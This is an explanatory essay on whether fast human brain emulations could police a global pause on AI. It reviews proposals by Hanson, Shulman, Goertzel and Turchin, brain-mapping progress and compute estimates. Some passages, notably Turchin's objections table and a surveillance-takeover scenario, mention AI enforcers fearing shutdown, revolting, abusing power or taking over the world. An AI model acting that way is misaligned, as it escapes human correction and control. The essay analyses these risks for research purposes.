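# Could a Population of Fast Human-Level Emulations Enforce a Global Pause on AI Development?

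## What is the proposal, and where did it come from?

A whole brain emulation, or upload, is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. A small literature going back to the 1990s covers what would follow if somebody did. One suggestion is that many copies of such minds, thinking much faster than biological people, could serve as a world police force against dangerous AI. They might look for dangerous AI projects, shut them down, or check that states were keeping a promise not to start them.

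The proposal is attractive because a pause, meaning a worldwide halt to developing AI systems above an agreed level of danger, is easier to call for than to maintain. In July 2026, for example, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in almost every field) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) gives the usual objection, which is that rival governments would not trust each other enough to stop, and even if they could detect every breach, they would have no way to enforce the pause on a large state that refused. A police force of emulations is one answer to that objection, though an odd one, because it would use one technology that does not yet exist to restrain another.

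### Emulations, imitations and agents

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Robin Hanson, an economist who had spent nine years in AI research, compared making an upload to porting a program to a new machine. A programmer can port software without understanding how it works, as long as they know the language it was written in. To port a brain, neuroscientists would first learn how each small unit (a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells) changes state in response to its neighbours. A scanner would then take a real brain apart and record every unit, its state and its connections, and a computer would run the whole model. If the model of each unit is good enough, the whole should act like the original person, even if its builders never worked out how a brain produces thought.

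Operators can copy, save and speed up a mind that runs as software, which nobody can do to a biological human. To copy it, they read out its state and write it into a second machine while the first keeps running. The two minds start out identical and diverge as their experiences differ. Operators can also store a snapshot, or saved state, and later start new copies from it or reset a misbehaving copy to it. The speed-up is how many times faster than a biological human the emulation thinks. At a speed-up of 1,000, one day outside is 1,000 days, or nearly three years, for the emulation. Running an emulation faster gives it more time to think but doesn't make it more intelligent than its original.

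A human imitation, by contrast, is an AI system trained to behave like a human without copying any brain. Alexey Turchin, who writes on catastrophic risk and life extension, has published a crude example, a "sideload" of himself, which is a very long prompt of personal facts that makes a language model answer as he might. He says it is neither a copy nor an upload, and that its main weaknesses are the size limits on prompts and gaps in the personal data. An emulation would behave like its original in a new situation because it would run the same machinery. The builders of an imitation have evidence that it will do so only in situations resembling those in its data, and an enforcer would spend much of its time in other situations.

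Today's AI agents are language models that act through software tools. Their operators can already copy them, save them, reset them and run many at once, but these agents are not meant to reproduce any particular person. An emulation would add a known human character, with motives that people have some experience in judging. The case for using emulations as enforcers has to rest mostly on that addition.

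### Four jobs that get mixed together

Writers on this subject often don't specify the mechanism. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a successful emulation that raises its own intelligence and then will "somehow prevent AGI from killing everyone". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking.) That "somehow" could refer to at least four different jobs.

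One part of the proposal is monitoring to find banned AI projects. An early version of this idea appears in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, a conference abstract by Anna Salamon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. She expected fast emulations, copied many times, to make it easier to monitor AI that came later and was less humanlike.

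Compelling compliance is harder than watching for violations, because somebody has to seize the chips, cut the power or arrest the staff, possibly against the wishes of a government with an army. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, concluded that a United Nations agency able to do this would need its own forces and would amount to a world government built to contain AI. The Internet Governance Project objects that even with perfect monitoring, there would be nobody to compel compliance.

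Checking compliance with an agreement between states needs less force, because the inspectors go where the parties have agreed to let them, report what they find, and leave punishment to the parties.

The remaining job is safety research while others are behind. Salamon gave the best-known version in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a 2011 talk that MIRI (2014) lists as joint work with Carl Shulman. Suppose one country leads an arms race by four years, as she said the United States did with the atomic bomb, and reaches emulation first. If its emulations run at 1,000 times human speed, they can do four thousand years of safety work in those four years. Salamon also made clear that this situation would not last, since simulated researchers could design AGI faster too. She said the process would end either in AGI or in some stable halt to research. Enforcement would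 have to supply that halt, because safety research restrains nobody and the runner-up would still reach emulation four years later.

### From uploads to a nanny

Hanson's 1994 essay is about the economics of uploads and gives them no policing role. He argued that if AI written from scratch proves hard, uploads may arrive first, copy themselves in enormous numbers and drive wages down to what it costs to run them. He was sceptical of bans because, without a world government or strong agreements among states, some country would develop uploads anyway and a ban would only have delayed them. Even under a world government, people might use cryptography to upload in secret. He preferred taxing uploads to forbidding them, and saw no clear military consequences beyond cheaper labour and the shocks of a fast transition. The same doubts apply to a ban on AI, and anyone proposing uploads as the enforcers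 has to explain how they would overcome those doubts.

Sixteen years later, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) gave a reason why it might. Shulman expected competition to favour superorganisms, his term for groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group would outproduce its rivals because its members would let operators delete a tired copy and start a rested one in its place, which self-interested workers would resist. This willingness would also make the group a formidable government. Copies of one trusted saved state could fill an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, with regular resets to stop their views from drifting, and there could be enough copies to assign one to every resident. Two nations that distrust each other could also send joint teams of copies to inspect each other's compliance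 with a treaty on dangerous technology.

Shulman's paper contains nearly the whole enforcement idea, though for a different purpose. He worried mainly that emulations would compete until they retained nothing humans value. He names weapons of mass destruction and experiments on emulations as targets. Applying the scheme to AI laboratories is a natural extension, but it is harder in one respect. In his scenario emulations already run much of the economy, whereas a pause on AI would need them earlier. He also noted that the same apparatus could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

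The idea of a guardian against AI in particular arose separately. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), Ben Goertzel, who builds general-purpose AI systems, proposed an AI "mildly" smarter than people, as far above them as they are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and command of a huge robot force. It would keep the planet under control while humanity worked out how to reach a good Singularity, the hypothetical point at which smarter-than-human machines transform the world. The Nanny would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, quickly raising its own intelligence, or doing anything a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it. It would have to block technologies that threatened its mission and hand over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel called arbitrary. In the journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny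 to Delay the Singularity* (2012), the Nanny might also hold off the Singularity permanently.

His argument has five premises: nobody can practicably halt technology; small groups can do ever more damage with ever fewer resources; humans are losing the ability to monitor all this; a Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that reliably brings about a good Singularity; and a permanent freeze would be undesirable. The most damaging reply was to the fourth. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Salamon thought that building a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of building a safe superintelligence. If they were right, a Nanny would not provide extra time to solve those problems.

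Goertzel did not have an emulation in mind, and two of his remarks count against using one. He thought an AI that closely copied the brain might be harder to "nannify", because its designers would understand it poorly. And when critics asked why the Nanny would not become a dictator, he answered that the saying that power corrupts describes human psychology, not intelligent systems in general. That defence would not apply to a human emulation, which would have a human psychology.

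### Turchin's human guardian

Turchin still proposed giving the job to a human. He sets out his reasoning in two working drafts, one on uploads and one on narrow AI, meaning systems that are strong only in limited fields.

In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin starts from the belief that nobody knows how to make a self-improving superintelligence safe. Good engineering practice would then be not to build AGI. But one builder holding back would not stop the others, and no authority can monitor every laboratory and individual. He thinks that only an AI could watch the whole world, and that only this kind of control could reliably prevent other catastrophes such as engineered pandemics. He states the result as a paradox, that AGI must both exist and not exist, following a Soviet school of engineering that solved problems by finding the contradiction in them.

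A superintelligent guardian like Goertzel's cannot resolve this, because controlling the guardian raises the original problem again. So the guardian should lack some part of what makes a full artificial general intelligence. Turchin suggests removing its independent agency, by making it an extension of people, or removing its general intelligence, which leaves narrow AI. One could also remove the artificial part and start from a human being.

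Turchin takes that last path in *First human upload as AI Nanny*. He sees alignment, the task of giving an AI the values its makers intend, as the problem of a weaker agent controlling a stronger one whose values take a different form. An upload narrows the gap between them because it has human values and common sense, and people know how humans usually fail. Its operators can increase its output by speeding it up or adding copies, and can reverse either change. He estimates that a thousandfold speed-up improves performance only by about log(1000), which is between three and ten depending on the base. The upload also could not easily redesign itself, because its code would be a tangle of some 10^15 bytes and its working memory would be no bigger than a person's. He adds that it could not hide its thoughts, because they would be readable as inner speech. This seems the weakest of his claims,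 since plenty of human thinking never reaches words.

He then lists objections, more candidly than most advocates would.

| Weakness | Turchin's reply |
|---|---|
| An upload may fail to prevent superintelligence, or even supply insights for it | Preventing it would be this upload's task |
| Humans have messy values, and some commit terrible crimes | Bad behaviour is not the default, and narrow AI can correct it |
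| A slightly wrong copy could have values that only resemble human ones | Testing would allow correction |
| Its goals may be opaque, and it may fail in hidden ways | Humans can understand their goals; messy systems cope well with a messy world |
| Humans fear shutdown, abuse power, revolt, suffer mental illness and may feel enslaved | None at this point |
| Uploads might evolve unpredictably | Seal the mind's contents and change only its speed |
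| Small tweaks might unbalance it | None |
| A brain-like AI may be hard to turn into a Nanny | People know the brain better than any other general intelligence |
| Science cannot yet model even a worm's brain, and early uploads may need the largest supercomputers | Model the brain's functions instead of scanning it |
| The research may speed up dangerous brain-like AI | Neural networks have already taken the field that way |
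| The project may enslave a human being | None |

The first reply assumes what it needs to prove. Several of the others rely on testing, or on a "scaffold" of narrow AI that would record the upload's thoughts, regulate its emotions, reward useful behaviour and watch for mental illness. The scaffold might work, but it brings back the second agent, because whoever writes its rules is again trying to control a mind that may not want to be controlled.

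In his abstract, Turchin calls a functional model of the human mind, or a group of people strengthened by narrow AI, more plausible than an upload. He expects the group to belong to an organization like the US National Security Agency. The companion draft describes uploads as a more remote possibility that may follow a Nanny built from narrow AI. In that scenario, an intelligence service gains a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else), takes over the world, installs global surveillance, and then either bans advanced AI or lets it proceed slowly. Turchin says he is describing this course, not recommending it, and that it could be dangerous and immoral.

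This considerably weakens the case for emulations. If only an AI can watch the world, that is a reason to automate surveillance, which narrow AI can do without emulating a person. The upload draft also closes by saying that the path through uploads is safer "if we have a lot of time", and suggests gaining that time by accelerating brain research or by using an AI police to slow everything else. Under the second option, the pause would come first and provide the time to develop emulations.

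A variant discussed online in 2025 replaces the brain scan with a neural network trained from scratch to predict one person's actions, aided by recordings of that person's brain activity. Its supporters call the result an emulation, although it is really an ambitious human imitation. They want it mainly for research, at perhaps a hundred times the present speed, provided that others pause the more dangerous work. They mention enforcement only in passing, suggesting that a small team of early emulations might perform a pivotal act, a single decisive step that ends the danger.

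### What would have to be true

None of these writers sets out everything that enforcement by emulations requires. Assembled from their arguments and the objections to them, the list has seven conditions:

1. The minds exist before the AI they would have to stop.
2. Enough of them can run, and fast enough, on hardware the enforcers control.
3. They can detect banned projects, including hidden ones.
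4. They can compel a project to stop, or somebody will do it on their evidence.
5. They stay faithful to their mandate through copying, long service and the possession of power.
6. Somebody entitled to do so gives them authority.
7. The pause ends well, with neither a collapse back into the race nor a permanent regime.

The proposal needs all seven conditions to hold, which is less likely than any one of them holding. If each had an 80 percent chance, independently of the others, all seven would hold about 21 percent of the time. The 80 percent figure is invented, and the conditions are surely not independent, since a country far enough ahead to build emulations first would probably have the computers to run them. The difficulty of meeting the conditions also depends on the emulations' role. Treaty inspectors can leave the fourth condition to the states that sent them, while a guardian acting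 alone has to meet it by its own strength and will have a much harder time with the sixth.

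## Would human emulations exist before the AI they are meant to stop?

Emulations can police dangerous AI only if somebody builds them before that AI exists. As of the end of 2026, that looks unlikely. Neuroscientists have not yet faithfully emulated a worm with 300 neurons, and AI companies already use their models to help build better models.

*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 online summary of part of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, divides brain emulation into three steps: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a working model, and running the model on a computer. Bostrom expected gradual progress to produce the technology for all three by very roughly the middle of the century.

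The last step is the furthest along. In 2024 researchers ran a network of 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors at about 1/120th of natural speed, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong. The run tested the computers but did not emulate a person's mind, because the neurons were highly simplified and nobody has a map of a human brain from which to copy the connections.

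### Scanning a brain

A scan should yield a connectome, a map of every neuron and the synapses that join them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes the usual method. Technicians chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Most of the figures below come from this report and are current as of late 2025.

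| Animal | Neurons | Largest map that shows single synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system, from about ten datasets |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way |
| Fruit fly (male) | 166,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 16,000 neurons |

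In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain presented the fly map in *See a map of the male fruit fly brain* on behalf of Google, the Janelia research campus and their partners. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as the fly. The human sample in the table is 0.00007 percent of a brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Most of the money goes to people who correct the software's errors in tracing neurons. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons) cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading another $7–21 billion.

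AI is good at this kind of tracing, so most of the proofreading cost may disappear, but the laboratory work would remain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a rough plan for scanning a human brain in one year. Technicians would cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks, treat each block chemically for several days and image them all on about 16,000 microscopes, for roughly $4 billion. Nobody has yet combined the fast optics in the plan with its tissue treatment. A government could afford the project, but the scan destroys the brain, so scanning could not safely start until researchers knew what they had to record.

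### From a wiring diagram to a working model

Biologists published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, but they still cannot derive the worm's behaviour from it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that helps explain why. Researchers stimulated individual neurons in the worm's head and measured how the signal spread between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signal often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. The best worm model so far reproduces the animal's zigzag crawl, but it cannot learn and does not correspond to any particular worm.

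In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a model fly brain to a virtual body. According to its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the brain model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, taken from a real fly's connectome. The virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload* says the brain model predicts motor behaviour with 95 percent accuracy, though its known successes are in narrow circuits such as those for feeding and grooming.

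Much of the simulated fly's competence comes from outside the brain model. More than 1,000 neurons carry commands from a real fly's brain to its body. Eon's engineers used a few of them, set by hand how strongly each affects movement, and left the walking to controllers trained to imitate real flies. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

A few weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington showed that such a demonstration proves little. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that they connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and taught it to walk by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Worms have no legs, so the walking must have come from the training. If the builders of an emulated police officer used machine learning to fill gaps in their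 model, its convincing speech could also come from the training rather than from the emulated brain.

Learning is probably the largest gap. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* sorts the behaviour of neurons by timescale. Physiologists have known for decades the equations that describe how a neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds. Synapses also strengthen and weaken over minutes or hours, and the brain grows and prunes connections over days or weeks, but nobody knows the rules for these slower changes well enough to simulate them. The microscopes that can resolve a synapse in enough detail destroy the tissue, so researchers cannot look at the same synapse twice.

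The memo proposes learning the rules neurons follow by growing them in dishes, stimulating them and measuring the results. A million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many are needed. Small errors in the rules might matter a great deal, since antidepressants alter emotional processing and changing one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation with such errors might resemble the original person after years on a drug. That would undermine the reason for using emulations as enforcers, which is that people already know their character.

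### davidad's plan

davidad, the online name of the researcher David Dalrymple, has presented what he calls the first concrete plan he has seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. He discussed it in 2023 with Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's co-author on a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI. In their dialogue, *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, the price under discussion is about $500 billion over 15 years.

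davidad starts from the speed of thought. People react quickly, so single neurons must respond faster still, and in that time chemicals can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse. Any other fast processing must be electrical, and in living tissue voltage differences exist only across membranes. A scanner can therefore ignore most of a cell's contents, including its DNA, and concentrate on membranes and synapses.

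davidad thinks that emulating a brain requires data on the proteins in its cell membranes, as well as the map of shapes and connections that many people consider sufficient. These proteins turn incoming chemicals into electrical signals and determine how long the signals last. He expects at least dozens of importantly different kinds, and he thinks the brain stores much of its memory in the density of receptor proteins at each synapse. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but very little of its chemistry, so his plan uses expansion microscopy, in which technicians swell the tissue with a gel until a light microscope can see the synapses, then mark the proteins with fluorescent labels. Because there are more kinds of protein than distinguishable colours, chemists would have to repeatedly wash out one set of labels and apply the next, or build molecules that carry several colours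 as a barcode. davidad put the chance that membrane proteins would be a blocker at about 70 percent.

davidad gave about 30 percent to glia, the brain cells that are not neurons. Another participant pointed to evidence that glia are electrically active and influence how synapses change. davidad replied that any computation in glia probably also depends on their membrane proteins, and that the scan would cover them anyway.

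The price depends largely on whether the brain's proteins have to be labelled. By one calculation in the dialogue, a fully expanded brain would fill 1.9 cubic metres, and imaging it in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion. If the shape and size of a synapse reveal its proteins, X-rays from 300 synchrotron beamlines could image the brain for about $3 billion. But researchers would first have to label the proteins in samples from every brain region to find out whether shape and size are enough.

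A reader commenting on the dialogue points out a gap in the argument from speed. Most of the thinking people care about takes minutes or longer, which may be long enough for the slower chemical changes to matter. davidad has reportedly said that his uploads might resemble the patient H.M., who could no longer form new memories after brain surgery. An emulation like that could not follow an investigation from one day to the next.

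Another participant thought the most plausible obstacle was the slow loop between experiment and simulation. When a simulation disagrees with living tissue, the fault could lie in the simulation, the scan, the experiment or a mechanism nobody has thought of, and each check requires more laboratory work. With so many adjustable numbers, a team could also tune a wrong model until it fitted the data very well. The suggested remedy is to practise on organoids, small lumps of human neurons grown in a dish. Researchers would record an organoid while it lived, slice and scan it, and test whether the scan predicted the recording. Nobody in the dialogue knew of a team trying this.

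### The timing objection

AI research is moving much faster than brain emulation research and has far more money. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts worldwide spending on AI research and development at $100–200 billion a year, and funding for brain emulation probably in the low tens of millions. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. AI can speed up parts of emulation research, but neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature however good the software is.

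The online summary of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that faithful emulation of brains with under a million neurons is increasingly plausible, potentially within the decade. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives "a few decades" for a human brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. It also says that nearly everybody who has considered the question expects AGI to come first.

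Some people argue, without relying on dates, that anyone who can run a human emulation has enough computing power for human-level AI, and probably for something well beyond it, because a detailed emulation wastes most of its computing power on simulating biology. The memo quotes an estimate that the brain's useful work needs only about a thousandth of the computing power of a detailed emulation. But someone with enough hardware may still not know what program to run. Hanson argued in 1994 that porting a brain might be easier than understanding one, and if AI had stalled, emulations could still have come first. AI has instead advanced rapidly over the last few years, so it is now hard to believe that emulations will come first.

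Supporters of emulation have two replies. The first is that governments could obtain a pause by other means and use the time to develop emulations. The memo's author, a sceptic, agrees that this is the best case for emulation, and assumes that such a pause has the same chance of collapsing each month. If the average pause lasts as long as emulations take to build, the probability that they arrive in time is then 1/*e*, or about 37 percent. Raising it to 80 percent requires an average pause about four and a half times as long as the building work, or 67 years if that work takes davidad's 15 years.

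According to the memo, the work might take only about a year if AGI did the research, so a much shorter pause would be enough. But a pause would presumably forbid using AGI. A pause early enough to prevent AGI would put emulation researchers back on the slow schedule. If the pause came later, they could keep to the fast schedule only by running the kind of system that everyone else had agreed not to run.

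The second reply is to accept this and give the job to a limited AI under close control. Salamon raised the possibility in her talk that partial AGI would produce emulations, which would then produce more sophisticated AGI. Whether a limited AI would be enough depends on which parts of the work it has to do. A participant in the dialogue on davidad's plan ranked these parts by difficulty. Tracing neurons in images is the easiest, and machine learning has been helping with it since 2017. Modelling the nervous system is harder, designing better microscopes is harder still, and running the factories and repairing the machines is hardest. The participant thought this last part requires something close to a superintelligence that can maintain a fleet of robots by itself. Human technicians could do it instead, but they could not easily supply the scientific judgement to notice that a model lacks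 an important mechanism. An AI with that judgement would be a capable general researcher.

Even then the schedule is tight. The memo's author allows six months if everything works the first time, but expects more than a year in practice, because the learning rules are needed before trials on mice, and those trials must succeed before a human is scanned. Competitors with similar AI would have that year to improve it. Unless the leader was far ahead or something else held the others back, the emulations would start work after the AI they were meant to stop had been built. They might take over a pause that others had already maintained for years, but they are very unlikely to start one.

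### Does the research bring the danger closer?

Opponents of emulation research argue that it makes dangerous AI arrive sooner. Salamon noted that its three main inputs (hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience) also speed up brain-like AI. The greatest worry is a project that gets only partway. Before a team can emulate a whole person, it will have learned how particular circuits compute and how synapses learn, and AI companies could use those discoveries in systems with no human motives. Keeping the discoveries secret would be difficult because the project would take decades and involve thousands of staff. A complete emulation might justify the risk, but very hard projects often stall, and this one would then have created the risk without producing an emulation.

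The record so far suggests that emulation research would do little to speed up AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* lists 20 major innovations in deep learning, the method behind current AI, and finds a strong influence from neuroscience in only two of them, the idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used on images, both from before 1990. On that basis, $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. This is decent evidence about money spent now, but weaker evidence about a project close to success, because neuroscientists have never yet had the brain's learning rules to share with AI developers.

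A team could reduce the risk of speeding up AI by mapping the brain's connections without studying its learning rules. But the resulting emulation could not form lasting memories and would make a poor enforcer, so the most hazardous knowledge is also the most necessary for enforcement. AI is probably advancing so quickly without neuroscience that a little extra help hardly matters, but accepting this means accepting the objection that AI would arrive before the emulations.

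### Could something else stand in?

Human imitations and AI agents are easier to build than emulations and already exist in some form, so they could enforce the pause instead. But they may lack the advantages supporters claim emulations would have, such as holding human values, failing in familiar ways and finding it hard to improve themselves.

An imitation of a person may not share that person's values. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the brain that produced it. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary does not mention, the model would probably invent one, whereas a true emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. The data is also likely to lack evidence of how loyal an enforcer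 would be under pressure, since few people have ever held that kind of power.

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* considers training a large network on recordings of brain activity, which would supply more information than a diary. Thiergart worried that the network might match a person's inputs and outputs while working differently inside, and then behave unpredictably in new situations. Another participant in the discussion, who called such minds "humanish", was more hopeful because researchers could test whether the network's responses had the same causes as in a living brain. But those tests require much of the knowledge of real brains that training on recordings was supposed to make unnecessary.

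Current AI agents have learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that this makes emulations unnecessary as a reference for what people want. But an enforcer also has to act on those values when nobody can check.

The arguments about familiar failures are more evenly balanced. People have long practice at noticing when another person is frightened, exhausted or corrupt, and an emulation would presumably show the same signs. An imitation might show them only where its training data did. But the memo points out that developers can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain, and will have put much more effort into testing the model. It also says a badly made emulation might be "effectively drunk or insane". An early emulation could well be less predictable than a thoroughly tested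 agent, even if a perfect emulation would be more predictable.

Difficulty of self-improvement is the property of emulations that carries over least well to trained imitations. Like Turchin, Salamon thought a brain was too tangled to redesign easily, but she added that operators could still try variations and copy whichever worked. Even for emulations, then, the difficulty only slows self-improvement. A trained network is just as tangled, but its developers can improve on it without untangling it, by training a larger one or training the same one for longer, so an imitation would stay at human level only as long as its operators chose to keep it there.

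An imitation good enough to replace a human inspector in every part of the job would be close to AGI by the usual definition, so a strict pause would ban it. The enforcers would need an exemption from their own rule, which would give every government that distrusted them a reason to ask for one too.

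## How many emulations could run, how fast, and what would the speed buy?

Suppose somebody does build a working emulation in time to police AI. The size and speed of the police force then depend mainly on two numbers: *C*, the available compute in operations per second, and *c*, the compute that one emulation needs to think at normal human speed. If doubling an emulation's speed doubles its cost, a mind with speed-up *S* uses *c* × *S* operations per second, and *N* such minds use *N* × *c* × *S*. The total cannot exceed *C*, so

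*N* × *S* ≤ *C*/*c*

Operators can divide this budget among many slow minds, a few fast ones or a mixture, as long as the minds' speed-ups total no more than *C*/*c*. With a budget of 10,000, they could run three planners at 1,000 times human speed, 40 analysts at 125 times and 2,000 inspectors at normal speed.

The formula gives an upper limit. It assumes that cost rises in proportion to speed, and that the chips have enough memory and can exchange data quickly enough.

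### What one emulation costs

Nobody knows *c*, because nobody knows how much of the brain's biology a faithful emulation has to include. The 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom estimated *c* for several levels of detail, and AI Impacts (2015), a research project on the future of AI, lists three of them. A network of simple neurons that send each other spikes needs 10^18 operations per second. Modelling the electrical behaviour of each part of each cell needs 10^22, and adding the cell's chemistry needs 10^25. Experts at the workshop that led to the roadmap leaned towards something like the electrical level, so 10^18 is optimistic.

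Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and give the roadmap's range as 10^15 to 10^30. Their own 2025 estimates cover two fairly simple designs. In one, each neuron adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. In the other, each neuron has five compartments with realistic ion channels, and synapses weaken with use and recover over a few seconds. They conclude that a human brain would need a very large cluster, but no larger than xAI's Colossus, which then had 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a theoretical 10^20 operations per second. But neither design could form lasting memories. A highly detailed model might use hundreds of compartments per neuron, and the physicist Richard Jones, whom *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* mentions as a sceptic, argues that a simulation would have to model molecules, which he considers infeasible.

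Some much lower figures are for the computing power needed to match human abilities, and reproducing a particular person probably takes far more. AI Impacts quotes the engineer Eric Drexler's view that machines with 10^15 operations per second already exceed the brain's basic functional capacity. Drexler compared AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar narrow tasks. A report from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving calls this the functional method, which starts with a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do and scales up to the whole brain.

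### The world's supply of chips

Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts chips to H100 equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can do. One H100 does about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision that Zanichelli and colleagues use for emulations, so the running chips could together do 1.2 to 1.6 × 10^22 operations per second.

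The stock has grown since, tripling in 2025. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. By the end of 2026 the world will probably have between 3 and 5 × 10^22. The examples below use 10^22, which is slightly low but easy to scale.

With *C* at 10^22 and *c* at 10^18, the budget is 10,000, so all the world's AI hardware could run 10,000 minds at normal speed, or one mind at 10,000 times normal speed. A team of fifty at 10,000 times normal speed would need 5 × 10^23 operations per second, or fifty times the world's stock. Shulman's idea of a copy for every resident, applied to 8 billion people, would need 8 × 10^27, or 800,000 times the stock.

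| Cost of one emulation (*c*) | Level of detail | Minds at normal speed on 10^22 | Hardware for fifty minds at 10,000 times | Hardware for 8 billion observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | Lowest figure in the roadmap's range | 10 million | 5 × 10^20 | 8 × 10^24 |
| 10^18 | Simple spiking neurons | 10,000 | 5 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^27 |
| 10^22 | Electrical behaviour of each cell part | 1 | 5 × 10^27 | 8 × 10^31 |
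| 10^25 | Cell chemistry | 1/1,000 | 5 × 10^30 | 8 × 10^34 |

A thousandfold change in *c* would greatly change what the proposal could achieve. At 10^15, the fifty fast minds would fit on a twentieth of the world's chips. At 10^21, all the world's chips could run only ten people at ordinary speed, and at 10^25 they could run only one mind, which would take almost three years to do a day's thinking. The plausible values of *c* span much more than a factor of a thousand, so any confident estimate of the number of emulated police rests on a guess about the biology.

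Adding chips would close these gaps only slowly. If the stock kept growing by 2.5 to 3 times a year, it would reach fifty times 10^22 in about four years and 800,000 times 10^22 in 12 to 15 years. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can continue for long. Spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output, and Epoch thinks that spending much more is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy, which a pause on AI would presumably prevent.

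The enforcers would not get every chip either. Epoch AI finds that five companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, with about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, could have run 1,700 emulations at 10^18 FLOP/s each if it had stopped everything else. It reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year, when it had about a million H100-equivalents on average. At that price, one emulation at normal speed, using 1,000 chips, would cost about $16 million a year. Electricity is also a constraint. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's stock, then a little over 15 million H100-equivalents, would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption. A single emulation at 10,000 times normal speed would use 10 million chips, which would need more power than New York City. Cooling and other equipment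 would roughly double that.

AI agents need much less compute than emulations. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the compute produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models. Even if those chips could perform 10^23 operations per second in total, they would run only 100,000 emulations at 10^18 each. Each emulated officer would use compute that could run hundreds or thousands of agents, so emulations make sense only for work where a trusted human character is worth giving up that many agents.

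### Memory and distance

Running 10,000 slow minds takes as many operations per second as running one mind 10,000 times as fast, but it takes 10,000 times as much memory, because each mind has its own synapses to keep track of. A human brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. At eight bytes per synapse, one emulation occupies 0.8 to 8 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the ten million H100s needed for 10^22 operations per second hold 800 petabytes, enough for only 100 to 1,000 minds. Copies of the same person could share some of this data at first, but their synapses would change as they learned different things.

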